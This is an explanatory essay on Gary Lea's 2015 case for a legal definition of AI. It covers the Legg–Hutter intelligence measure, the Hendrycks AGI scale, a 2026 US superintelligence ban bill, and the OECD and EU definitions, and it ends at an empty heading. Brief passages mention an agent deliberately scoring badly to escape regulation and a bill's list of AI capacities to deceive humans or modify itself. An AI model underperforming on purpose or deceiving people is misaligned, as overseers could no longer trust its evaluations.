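# Gary Lea's argument for a legal definition of artificial intelligence

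## What did Gary Lea argue?

Gary Lea is a legal researcher who held a visiting post in artificial intelligence (AI) regulation at the Australian National University in 2015. He was an adjunct associate professor at the University of Canberra between 2010 and 2014, and the legal publisher Family Law describes him as an independent trade mark consultant. In September 2015 he wrote a short article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. The World Economic Forum republished it that month as *Why we need a legal definition of artificial intelligence*.

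Anyone drafting a law about AI has to define AI, but experts disagree on what it is. Lea argued that lawmakers could not wait for them to agree. He proposed starting from a definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments.

### What a legal definition does

A statute often sets its scope in two separate clauses. One states what the law applies to ("this Act applies to AI systems"). The other is the legal definition, which fixes the meaning of the words in the first clause ("AI system means ...") so that a court can decide whether a given case falls under them. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett divides a law's scope into what it regulates, whom, where and when. A definition of AI mainly affects the first of these, which lawyers call the material scope.

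Suppose a town bans motor vehicles from its footpaths to protect pedestrians. If the by-law defines a motor vehicle as any vehicle driven by a motor, it also bans electric wheelchairs, which the town never meant to keep off the paths. This definition is over-inclusive because it covers cases that the law does not need to cover to achieve its purpose. If the drafters instead specify a petrol or diesel engine, the by-law allows wheelchairs but also fast electric motorbikes. That wording is under-inclusive because it misses a case that the law needs to cover to protect pedestrians.

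Schuett bases his objections to both faults on higher law. Over-inclusive wording violates the European Union's principle of proportionality, which bars a measure from going further than its objective requires, and under-inclusive wording makes a law less effective. He also requires definitions to be precise. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning. In some legal systems, a court may therefore strike down a law because of a poor definition.

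### The argument of September 2015

Lea begins by claiming that laws and policies on AI "simply will not operate" without a usable definition. He writes that a definition is needed in every regulatory context, from truthful use of the term "AI" in product advertising to the treatment of automated weapons under the laws of war.

These examples raise different questions. An advertising regulator wants to know whether the buyer of an "AI" vacuum cleaner got what the label promised, and Lea describes the consumer's question as where to draw the line between actual AI and "just another programmable box". A military lawyer is more likely to ask how much of the decision to fire rests with the machine. It is hard to see how one definition could serve both purposes.

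Lea partly concedes this. He allows that lawmakers might end up with several definitions of AI, and compares the word "goodwill", whose meaning also depends on where it is used. He doesn't develop the comparison, which is a natural one for a trade mark specialist. In a dispute between traders, goodwill is the power of a business's name and reputation to attract customers, while in company accounts it is roughly what a buyer pays for a business above the value of its identifiable assets. Lawyers and accountants work with both meanings. Schuett counts Lea among the scholars who want a single legal definition of AI, but this is not quite right, because Lea wanted a first definition as a starting point.

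He then breaks the term into its parts. He calls "artificial" "hopefully, the easy bit", and says it can mean "not occurring in nature or not occurring in the same form in nature". He includes the words after "or" to cover machines that engineers might one day build from modified biological material. But those words also cover some animals. A border collie does not occur in nature in the same form, since people bred it from wolves, and it pursues goals capably in many settings. If the definition of intelligence covers animals, a border collie would therefore count as artificial intelligence. A court would be unlikely to accept this, and a drafter could easily exclude animals, but it shows that the definition of "artificial" needs some drafting too.

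"Intelligence" is harder to define. Philosophers tie it to consciousness, thought, free will and mind, which Lea calls the "Big Four", and they have argued over these since at least Aristotle. As evidence that no answer is near, Lea cites a 2014 summit hosted by the Russian technology billionaire Dmitry Volkov, whose guests included the philosophers Daniel Dennett, Paul Churchland and David Chalmers. The guests reached no consensus, and Chalmers suggested that none was likely within the next century.

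Lea therefore sets the philosophical questions aside, "at least for a while". He argues that a regulator's immediate interest is in the products of AI scientists and engineers, and any risks those products pose to public welfare or safety. From this he infers that what matters most, for now, is how most of those scientists and engineers treat intelligence.

According to Lea, definitions of artificial intelligence (AI) until the mid-2000s tended to compare it with human intelligence. This merely "passed the buck to psychologists", he argues, because someone still had to define human intelligence. Lea quotes John McCarthy, a pioneer of the field at Stanford University, who wrote in November 2007 that there was not yet a solid definition independent of human intelligence because researchers could not characterize in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent. Lea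 adds that, partly for this reason, much research had moved away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as broadly capable as a human, and towards systems for narrow tasks.

Legg and Hutter proposed Lea's preferred definition at about the same time. In its informal version, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A formula and AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, underlie this version. No computer can run AIXI exactly.

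McCarthy had already come close to this in 2007, when he defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, a definition that Schuett includes in his collection. McCarthy still wanted to know which computations count as intelligent, whereas Legg and Hutter look only at how well an agent does. Their approach has an advantage for regulators, because nobody has to settle what goes on inside the machine.

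Lea chose the definition for practical reasons. It does not depend on human beings, and it suggests steps that a regulator could manage: specifying some environments, specifying what counts as ability in them, and measuring that ability. It also covers learning, planning and problem solving without naming them, since an agent needs all of these to reach its goals. Lea did not think the definition was ready for use, and listed obstacles including the limits of AIXI and the need to test abilities one at a time.

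Despite Lea's criticism, some legal writing still defined AI by comparison with humans. Matthew Scherer, a legal scholar, proposed in 2016 to define AI as machines able to perform tasks that would be said to require intelligence if a human performed them. Like Lea, Schuett objects that such wording relies on human intelligence, whose definition is disputed.

### From engineers' products to engineers' words

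Lea's choice depends entirely on an inference in the middle of the article, from what regulators care about to how engineers use a word. He introduces it with "Logically, then", but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premise is about products and the harm they may do and the conclusion is about vocabulary. A building inspector, for example, cares about what architects make and whether it will fall down, but can do the job without asking what architects mean by "architecture".

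To complete his argument, Lea would need to show that the products that fit the engineers' idea of intelligence are the ones that carry the risks. He does not try to, and Schuett gives reasons for doubt. Many systems that achieve goals, such as game-playing programs, need no regulation. A system can also be dangerous because it fails at its goals. Schuett takes an example from Scherer, an autonomous vehicle that cannot reliably identify pedestrians. If the law defined AI as whatever achieves its goals, it would not cover that car, even though the car should be inspected.

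Lea could partly reply that Legg and Hutter offer a scale rather than a yes-or-no test, so the bad car would score low on it, and low scores are what a safety inspector looks for. This works if the law uses the scale to grade machines it already covers, but not if it uses the scale to decide which machines to cover, which was the problem Lea set out to solve. A threshold high enough to leave out the programmable boxes could also leave out the bad car.

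Lea also refers to a "majority" without offering a survey of how AI scientists and engineers use the word. Lea cites only the McCarthy passage and the definition by Legg and Hutter, who proposed it to replace a long list of earlier ones. The length of that list is itself a sign of disagreement, which has persisted at least over AGI, the more ambitious form of the technology. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions.

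A weaker claim survives, that a drafter who has no legal definition can sensibly start with a technical one. Legislators have done this. Schuett points to the US defence authorization act for the 2019 fiscal year, whose definition of AI draws heavily on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. But a definition used as a starting point has little authority. The UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a centre for technology law at the University of New South Wales, holds that no single definition of AI is best, and that wording suited to a university course may not suit the scope of a regulation. Lea comes close to this view in his remark about goodwill. He opened with a good question, about what the regulator wants, and he might have done better to stay with the risks instead of moving on to defining the term.

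### What the definition was for

A few weeks earlier, in *Who's to blame when artificial intelligence systems go wrong?* (August 2015), Lea had described two complementary parts of the kind of law he had in mind: regulation to make AI systems as safe as possible, and liability to establish who must pay when something goes wrong.

Lea's main example is a driverless tractor. Farmer A instructs it to drill seed in his own field, but it drills the seed in Farmer B's field instead. Farmer A gave proper instructions and had no further precautions to take, such as placing radio beacons at the field boundaries. Farmer B sues for negligence, so he has to show that somebody failed to take the care the law required. Farmer A is probably not liable. The manufacturer may be, but only after complicated argument about the duty and standard of care, which would cover what the industry's standards are and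 whether the manufacturer's specifications were appropriate in light of them. The court would also have to decide whether unwanted seed counts as damage to property or as pure economic loss, which courts are often reluctant to compensate in negligence cases. If one or more other companies wrote the software, Farmer B has more potential defendants to consider.

Lea's deeper worry is foreseeability. In negligence, a defendant is generally liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Lea argues that the further AI systems move from classical programming, the more they will behave in ways their makers could not have foreseen. He imagines a fully autonomous robot, a decade or two after the tractor, that accidentally injures or kills someone. If the law has not changed by then, nobody may be liable in negligence.

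Lea considers making the robot itself liable but is unconvinced, and quotes a friend who wondered whether AI systems would really come with "a hefty bank balance". Liability could instead fall on manufacturers and developers. One option is strict liability, which many countries already apply to defective products and which doesn't require the victim to prove fault. Another is a no-fault scheme that pays victims from a pool to which the AI industry contributes. To prevent accidents, Lea wants rigorous safety standards and a process for certifying systems against them, with expert advisory committees set up as soon as possible. The framework would have to avoid stifling innovation and allow countries to recognize each other's certificates.

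Lea does not define AI in the August article, which makes his remedies hard to apply. Without a line between AI and other machinery, no one can say who pays into the pool, or whether a tractor that follows a satellite signal along a fixed route needs a certificate or only one that has learned to find its own way. This is the best case for the thesis he published in September, but it concerns only new rules. Farmer B can bring his negligence claim under existing law without anyone defining AI, so the statement that laws "will not operate" without a definition is too broad.

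The two articles also fit together less well than their dates suggest. In the August article, negligence law fails when nobody could foresee a machine's behaviour. Legg and Hutter measure success across many environments, and a machine can be unpredictable without being successful in that sense, or successful without being unpredictable. The tractor would rank very low on their scale because it does one job in one kind of place, yet it is Lea's leading example of the harm that the law has to deal with. A definition drawn from his own liability argument would have been based on unpredictability, or on how far a machine acts without a person directing it.

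### Later writing

Three years later Lea published *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), a survey of research on the safety of AGI, with Hutter and Tom Everitt, both also at the Australian National University. They adopt the Legg–Hutter definition and give a reason that is absent from the 2015 articles, which is that it "measures what matters for control". If two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one that is much better at achieving goals will typically get its way, which is a reason to worry about machines that are better at this than people are. By the same measure, they write, every AI system of 2018 was less intelligent than a human, because each could achieve goals only in a narrow domain, such as driving a car.

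The review also includes a challenge to the definition from the researcher Eric Drexler, who had told Everitt and colleagues that a superhumanly capable system need not be an agent with goals. It could be a largely automated research process built from many specialized tools. If Drexler is right, a statute that refers to "an agent's ability" might not cover some of the most powerful systems. The review also defines AGI by comparison with people, as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Lea had criticized this sort of definition in 2015, but it is apparently hard to avoid.

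They report that public policy on AGI arguably did not exist. Governments had policy only on AI in general, mostly funding for research and a preliminary look at ethical, legal and social issues. The European Union and its industry partners, for instance, had committed more than 3 billion euros to AI and robotics research, but the Union's overall policy framework had not yet appeared. Professional and standards bodies had begun to write their own guidelines. The review does not propose a legal definition.

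Lea appears to have published nothing further on AI law. The closest work is *Constructivism and its risks in artificial intelligence* (2020), published in the journal *Prometheus* by a Gary R. Lea who is very probably the same person. It covers the social choices that go into building AI and the risks of races between research groups, companies and states. According to the paper, the field consists of different "tribes" with different approaches to rationality, and AI engineers have no universal model of rationality to draw on. This bears directly on the 2015 argument because, if this is right, a regulator who asks how the majority of engineers understand intelligence may well find that no majority view exists.

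## Could the definition he favoured work in a statute?

The Legg–Hutter definition could work in a statute even if engineers don't agree on what intelligence is, as long as a court could apply it. No court could apply the formula behind it, because no computer can calculate the scores exactly. The informal sentence Lea quoted is more usable, but somebody would still have to choose the environments and decide what counts as success in them, and those choices would settle most cases.

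### How the measure works

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up on two tossed coins and gets a reward for each correct guess. An agent that always guesses one head does well if the coins are fair. If they are heavily biased, a better agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. Nobody tells the agent its goal, so it has to learn which actions earn rewards.

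The score of an agent, π, is a weighted sum of its results in every environment that a computer program can describe:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here E is the set of environments, and V, which cannot exceed 1, is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 2⁻³, or 1/8, and each further bit halves the weight.

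There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give the simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will then tend to score well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also create a more practical problem for a regulator, because a program describing a busy road or a hospital ward would be very long. Performance there would therefore add almost nothing to the score, and performance in trivial games would dominate it.

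The measure also favours breadth over excellence. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have worked well and mostly repeats them. They are happy with this result because they set out to measure general intelligence.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. At each step it considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No program can do this, because no program can compute K for every environment.

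### Lea's hurdles

In The Conversation, Lea wrote that a computer can only approximate AIXI because of time and space limitations. But even a computer with unlimited time and memory could not run AIXI exactly. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as "limit-computable", which means that a program could make successive guesses at AIXI's next action and eventually settle on the right one, although nobody could tell when it had. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) denies that AIXI is limit-computable.

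AIXI's incomputability matters less for a statute than Lea feared, because a regulator has to score products and AIXI only marks the top of the scale. The bigger problem is that nobody can compute a product's exact score either, again because K is incomputable. Legg and Hutter say that they are offering a definition, not a practical test. They sketch an approximation in which a tester generates random programs that describe environments, runs the agent in each one and weights the results by program length.

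A statute could still use an approximate test, since the police use breath tests to estimate the alcohol in a driver's blood. But a laboratory cannot check an agent's estimated score against its true score, as it can check a breath test against a blood sample. Companies would also have a reason to cheat if a high score brought a product under the statute, and the cheapest way to avoid regulation might be to build a product that does badly on the test. The measure depends only on what an agent does, so it cannot distinguish an agent that is unable to succeed from one that deliberately does badly.

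Lea's next worry was that AIXI has no model of itself. AIXI considers only environments that a program can describe, and no program can describe AIXI, so it never considers a world that contains AIXI. Lea mentioned a new variant, "reflective AIXI", that might change this. It relies on an imaginary device from *Reflective Oracles* (2015), which answers questions about how machines will behave, including machines that consult the same device. A machine could ask the device what it is about to do and then do the opposite. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the device avoids this paradox by answering at random in such cases. An agent with access to the device can then reason about worlds that contain agents like itself.

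Later work has only partly removed the limitation. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls reflective AIXI an excellent approach, partly because an algorithm can approximate it more closely the longer it runs, but notes that the model still assumes unlimited computing power. Self-AIXI, another variant from 2023, predicts its own future actions but, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, still does not treat itself as part of its environment.

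None of this should trouble a drafter much, because the missing self-model is a defect of AIXI, not of the scale. A product with an excellent model of itself could still take the test. But the scale has a related gap. The agent and the environment only exchange signals, so nothing that happens in an environment can change the agent's own program. The score therefore does not measure a machine's ability to rewrite itself, which some American legislators now want to ban.

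Lea's last hurdle is the most serious of the three. To test and certify a machine, he wrote, regulators have to divide intelligence into sub-abilities such as movement and communication, and this may conflict with a definition that treats intelligence as general. An inspector certifying Lea's driverless tractor needs to know whether it can steer, stop and recognize the edge of a field, which can't be learned from a single overall score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a good example: you would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although AIXI would beat Google's driving system in environments unrelated to driving. Google's system starts with knowledge of our world that AIXI would have to learn while driving.

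The obvious fix is to test machines only in the environments that matter. A regulator could specify several hundred simulated roads and publish separate scores for steering, braking and so on. Lea seems to have had something like this in mind, and it would probably work as a certification scheme. But a good score would show that a machine drives well, not that it is AI. A conventional program might pass too, so the regulator would still need a way to distinguish AI from the "programmable box".

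### One product, two scores

K also depends on the choice of computer, a problem with the formula that Lea did not mention. The same task may need a short program in one programming language and a long one in another. Legg and Hutter therefore measured program length on a fixed reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Changing the machine alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits, however complicated the environment. But Legg and Hutter conceded that the change can alter how agents compare with one another.

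A hypothetical example shows how this could affect a statute. Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C. A specialist product scores 0.9 in A and 0 in B and C, while a generalist product scores 0.5 in all three.

| | First reference machine | Second reference machine |
|---|---|---|
| K for A, B, C | 1, 3, 3 | 3, 1, 3 |
| Weights for A, B, C | 1/2, 1/8, 1/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 1/8 |
| Specialist's score | 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125 |
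| Generalist's score | 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375 | 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375 |

If the statute defines AI as anything that scores at least 0.3, the specialist is AI on the first machine but not on the second, even though the product is the same and the two machines differ by only two bits on A and B.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI scores close to zero on some reference machines, and that an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum on others. In each case, they choose a machine that gives nearly all the weight to one environment. To give AIXI a low score, they use an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward forever. To give the idle agent a high score, they use one that stops all rewards as soon as an agent does anything. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence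 is "entirely subjective".

They also call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and no sensible drafter would choose one. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and the 2015 proofs do not refute that. But nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. One idea is to allow only machines that some standard machine can imitate with a short program. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes, this leaves the problem of choosing the standard machine.

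A legislature could end the argument by naming a machine in the statute. That choice would be harder to defend than other arbitrary legal lines, such as a voting age of 18, because people can at least debate whether 17-year-olds are mature enough to vote. A minister would probably struggle to explain to a company that it was regulated because of a choice between two idealized computers. The objection does not apply to the informal definition, because a regulator who lists the environments and sets their weights does not need K.

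### Success, failure and design

The informal definition still faces the lawyers' objection that it covers harmless game-playing programs and misses a car that cannot detect pedestrians. Schuett adds an objection, also made by Scherer, that such definitions replace one difficult word, "intelligence", with another, "goal". In the formula, the goal is whatever earns a reward, but in court it would often be unclear. Lea's tractor, which sowed the wrong farmer's field, achieved its goal if the goal was to sow seed, but failed if the goal was to sow Farmer A's seed on Farmer A's land.

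One reply is that a law could define AI by what engineers designed a system to do, regardless of how well it does it. Part of the definition in the US defence act for 2019 works this way, covering an artificial system "designed to act rationally", including a robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning and acting. The bad car would probably qualify, since its makers meant it to notice pedestrians and steer around them.

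Courts could handle the question of purpose. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts routinely infer or impute intent, and that intent in law has never been a simple report on someone's mental state. They are writing about responsibility for what AI systems do, but a court could use the same methods to infer a product's purpose from its specifications and advertising.

The reply brings the car within the definition, but it also leaves in the game-playing systems, whose makers designed them to win. A thermostat qualifies too, since its makers designed it to keep a room at a set temperature. Lea's definition excludes the thermostat by requiring "a wide range of environments". If the drafter restores those words, the car may no longer qualify, because its makers designed it only for roads. A design test also loses part of what attracted Lea to the definition, because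 it doesn't measure ability.

### Ten abilities and a human yardstick

A more recent proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), handles sub-abilities much better. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It follows a leading psychological theory of human cognition in dividing intelligence into ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, vision and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

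In the published results, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 scored the full 10% each for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7% for reasoning and 4% for vision. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things from experience. A regulator can read strengths and weaknesses directly from such a profile, and the calculation involves neither K nor a reference machine.

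The drawback is that this again measures machines against humans, which Lea wanted to avoid. Legg and Hutter had objected in 2007 to giving machines psychological tests made for people. Such tests assume that the test taker has abilities beyond tricks for answering the questions, but a computer program might have only the tricks. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by describing the tasks without fixing a set of questions, so that assessors can use the best tests available at the time. This makes the test harder to game, but two honest assessors could give the same product different scores, which would be awkward in court.

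The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues would make a poor threshold for a statute, and they did not write it for that purpose. It leaves out physical skills, so much of what makes Lea's tractor dangerous would not count. A system gets full marks in mathematics for reaching the level of an educated adult, so the scale does not distinguish that level from one far above it. A system with no long-term memory storage could never score more than 90%, so a law that applied only at 100% would not cover it, even if the system outperformed every human expert at everything else.

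### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill that would write a comparison with humans into criminal law. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

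*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary came out before the bill, and Cappelletti reports that the bill's own test is whether a system "exceeds" human cognitive ability. A system that only equalled people would therefore be illegal under the summary's wording but legal under the wording Cappelletti reports.

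The phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks" is close to Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments", and just as vague. If GPT-5's 2025 scores came before a jury, a prosecutor would point to the full marks in mathematics and writing, the defence would point to the zero for memory, and the summary's definition would not settle who was right. Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, opposed the plan on the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called a permanent ban too broad and the proposal "naive about the complexities in benchmarking". He preferred wording that compares new systems with the best existing ones and allows more powerful systems once their developers can show an independent authority that the systems are under control.

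Schuett had doubted that anyone could define general intelligence precisely enough for a statute, and suggested defining the capabilities that might lead to it. The bill also does this, by banning any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), others include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Read literally, the item on deception could cover a poker program that bluffs, which is as harmless as the game player in Schuett's example. A court might exclude such a program by holding that bluffing at poker could not lead to superintelligence.

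Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects more broadly that the list catches systems already in use. Any one characteristic on the list makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, and the sponsors stated in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that models from the AI company Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It is debatable whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

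This objection is hard to answer from the bill's wording alone. Casar had told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but that is consistent with a ban on the most capable ones. The bill's structure offers a better defence. The new department would approve advanced systems for deployment, and it would have little to approve if every advanced system were already illegal. A court might therefore read the list narrowly. Relying on that would be a considerable risk for developers, because the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations.

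In November 2026 Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. Reason notes that the term appears once in that bill, without a definition. Whoever drafts the skinny bill will therefore have to start by defining it.

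## How do the OECD and EU definitions compare with his?

The definitions adopted after 2015 by the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and the European Union refer to goals, as Lea's does, but unlike his they do not depend on how well a machine achieves them. They depend on whether a system "infers" how to produce its outputs. A system that infers badly, and in only one kind of setting, can still count as AI. This avoids most of the problems with the Legg–Hutter definition, including its incomputable formula, but whether a system counts as AI then depends almost entirely on what "infer" means.

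### From techniques to inference

The OECD first defined an "AI system" in a non-binding recommendation in 2019. The definition covered machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, for "human-defined objectives". It did not mention learning or inference, so a thermostat arguably qualified, because people set its objective and its decisions warm the room.

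The European Commission proposed a more concrete definition in its 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. The draft, quoted in Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), defined AI as software developed with at least one technique from a list. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the list had three groups: machine learning; approaches based on logic and encoded knowledge; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

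A company could check such a list fairly easily. But "statistical approaches" could cover an ordinary sales forecast, and any list of techniques goes out of date. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the legal scholar Paul Weitzel gives the example of a rule on abusive images that names an image-generating method common in 2018. By 2024 a different method was the most common, and the rule would not cover it. The Commission expected this problem and would have kept the list up to date itself, according to the draft's preamble, which EU Monitor reproduces.

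The OECD's member countries revised their definition in November 2023. The OECD's explanatory memorandum (2024) presents the changes as clarifications that keep the recommendation technically sound, and a post on its website explains each one. "Human-defined objectives" became "explicit or implicit objectives" because nobody programs all of the objectives of a system like ChatGPT, which acquires them partly by imitating human writing and partly from human feedback. The revision also added "content" to the outputs, to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, and the phrase "infers, from the input it receives", to stress the role of input.

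The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, dropped the list of techniques and followed the OECD definition closely. Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, gives the reasons as legal certainty, agreement with international organisations, and enough flexibility to cope with new technology. It adds that the definition should distinguish AI from simpler traditional software, and calls the capability to infer a key characteristic of AI systems. The OECD had likewise described its revision as a chance to align with the EU and Japan.

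The OECD and EU definitions did not match completely. The EU kept the phrase "operate with varying levels" of autonomy, which the OECD had dropped because readers might think that a single system's autonomy had to vary over time.

The OECD and the EU also understand "infer" differently. On the OECD's account, an object-recognition program infers while someone is using it, when it passes an image through its neural network and computes a label. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) put more weight on how developers built the system, especially whether they used machine learning or an approach based on logic and knowledge. The preamble and the guidelines thus bring back two of the three groups of techniques from the 2021 list, although the definition itself no longer mentions techniques.

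The US Congress had taken a different route in its defence authorisation act for the 2019 fiscal year. Section 238(g) lists five kinds of AI, and a system needs to fit only one:

- systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learn from experience;
- systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, thought or physical action;
- systems designed to think or act like a human;
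- techniques, such as machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task;
- systems designed to act rationally.

The last of these is close to Lea's proposal, but the second and third keep the comparison with people that he wanted to drop.

### Lea's starting point and the new texts

| | Lea (2015) | OECD (2023) and EU (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "Artificial": not found in nature, or not in the same form | "Machine-based" |
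| Aim | Goals | Explicit or implicit objectives |
| Test | Measured ability to achieve goals | Inferring how to generate outputs |
| Breadth | A wide range of environments | No requirement |
| Threshold | Needed, but not specified | None |

Lea worded "artificial" to allow for modified biological material. The Commission also includes biological systems "so long as they provide computational capacity", although "machine-based" sounds narrower than "artificial". Neurons grown in a dish and wired up to perform calculations could therefore qualify under both definitions. Lea's wording might also cover the border collie, but the EU's definition excludes it because the Commission requires an AI system to be based on machine operations.

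The definitions differ most in how they test whether something is AI. A threshold on Lea's scale might exclude the car that cannot recognise pedestrians, but the EU definition includes it as long as its developers trained it on data, however poor the result. The EU definition also doesn't require the car to be able to do anything except drive.

The EU text also makes disputes over goals easier to deal with. The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in documents such as instructions and sales materials. When Lea's tractor drills seed in the wrong field, a court can find that it had an objective without deciding whether the tractor achieved it. The court can usually consult a manual on the separate question of what the manufacturer meant the tractor to do.

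### One program through the seven elements

The Commission divides the EU definition into seven elements. A bank's hypothetical credit-scoring program illustrates them. The program multiplies an applicant's income, debts and missed payments by fixed weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of default. The bank found the weights by applying logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to records of past loans.

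1. **Machine-based:** the program runs on a computer.
2. **Autonomy:** an employee types in the figures, but nobody specifies the answer. The Commission accepts this as some degree of independence.
3. **Adaptiveness:** the weights never change after the bank starts using the program. This doesn't matter, because the Act only requires that a system "may" adapt.
4. **Objectives:** the program has an explicit one, which is to fit the past loans as closely as possible.
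5. **Inference:** the program learned its weights from labelled examples, which the Commission calls supervised learning, a kind of machine learning.
6. **Outputs:** the estimate is a prediction.
7. **Influence on an environment:** the bank refuses loans because of it.

The program passes, and most of the work falls on the fifth element. Almost any useful software would meet the other six.

The Commission then excludes four groups of systems, even though some can infer "in a narrow manner". Basic data processing follows fixed instructions written by people, as when a database finds last month's customers. Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding good approximate solutions. The Commission's example is a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions with a formula. Simple prediction includes forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The last group,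 systems for improving mathematical optimisation, includes machine learning that speeds up the physics calculations in a weather forecast.

It is unclear whether the bank's program belongs in the last group. The Commission excludes systems that accelerate or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". The bank could argue that it makes no sense to exclude a program that approximates logistic regression but not one that uses it. It could add that the Commission treats many years of established use as a sign that a system only does basic data processing, and lenders have used scoring formulas for decades. A regulator would reply that this exclusion is for systems that make calculations faster, whereas the bank's program helps decide who gets a loan.

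The exclusion for simple prediction probably doesn't help the bank. It covers systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", and a rule that gave every applicant the average default rate would do worse than the program. The exclusion also makes ability relevant at the very lowest level, although the rest of the definition ignores it, because a system trained by machine learning can fall outside the definition if it performs no better than a trivial rule.

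The answer matters to the bank because the Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The bank may have to manage the program's risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight, but only if the program is an AI system.

If an experienced loan officer had chosen the same weights by hand, the resulting program would give every applicant the same score as the learned one. But recital 12 would place it outside the EU definition, because it would follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". Legg and Hutter would rate the two programs equally, because their measure depends only on behaviour. The EU's approach is defensible if learned rules are more likely to contain patterns that nobody noticed or intended, but a rejected applicant is no better off because the rules were written by hand.

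The guidelines are also inconsistent about older kinds of AI. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that enable inference, but excludes the chess program, which works by searching. It says that early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which encoded doctors' knowledge, are AI, but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell the two kinds apart.

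The exclusions therefore settle the easy cases, such as a plain spreadsheet or a spam filter trained on labelled emails, but leave doubt about simple statistical models and handwritten expert systems. The Commission partly accepts this, saying that nobody should apply the definition mechanically and that an exhaustive list is impossible. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

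### Minecraft and Microsoft Word

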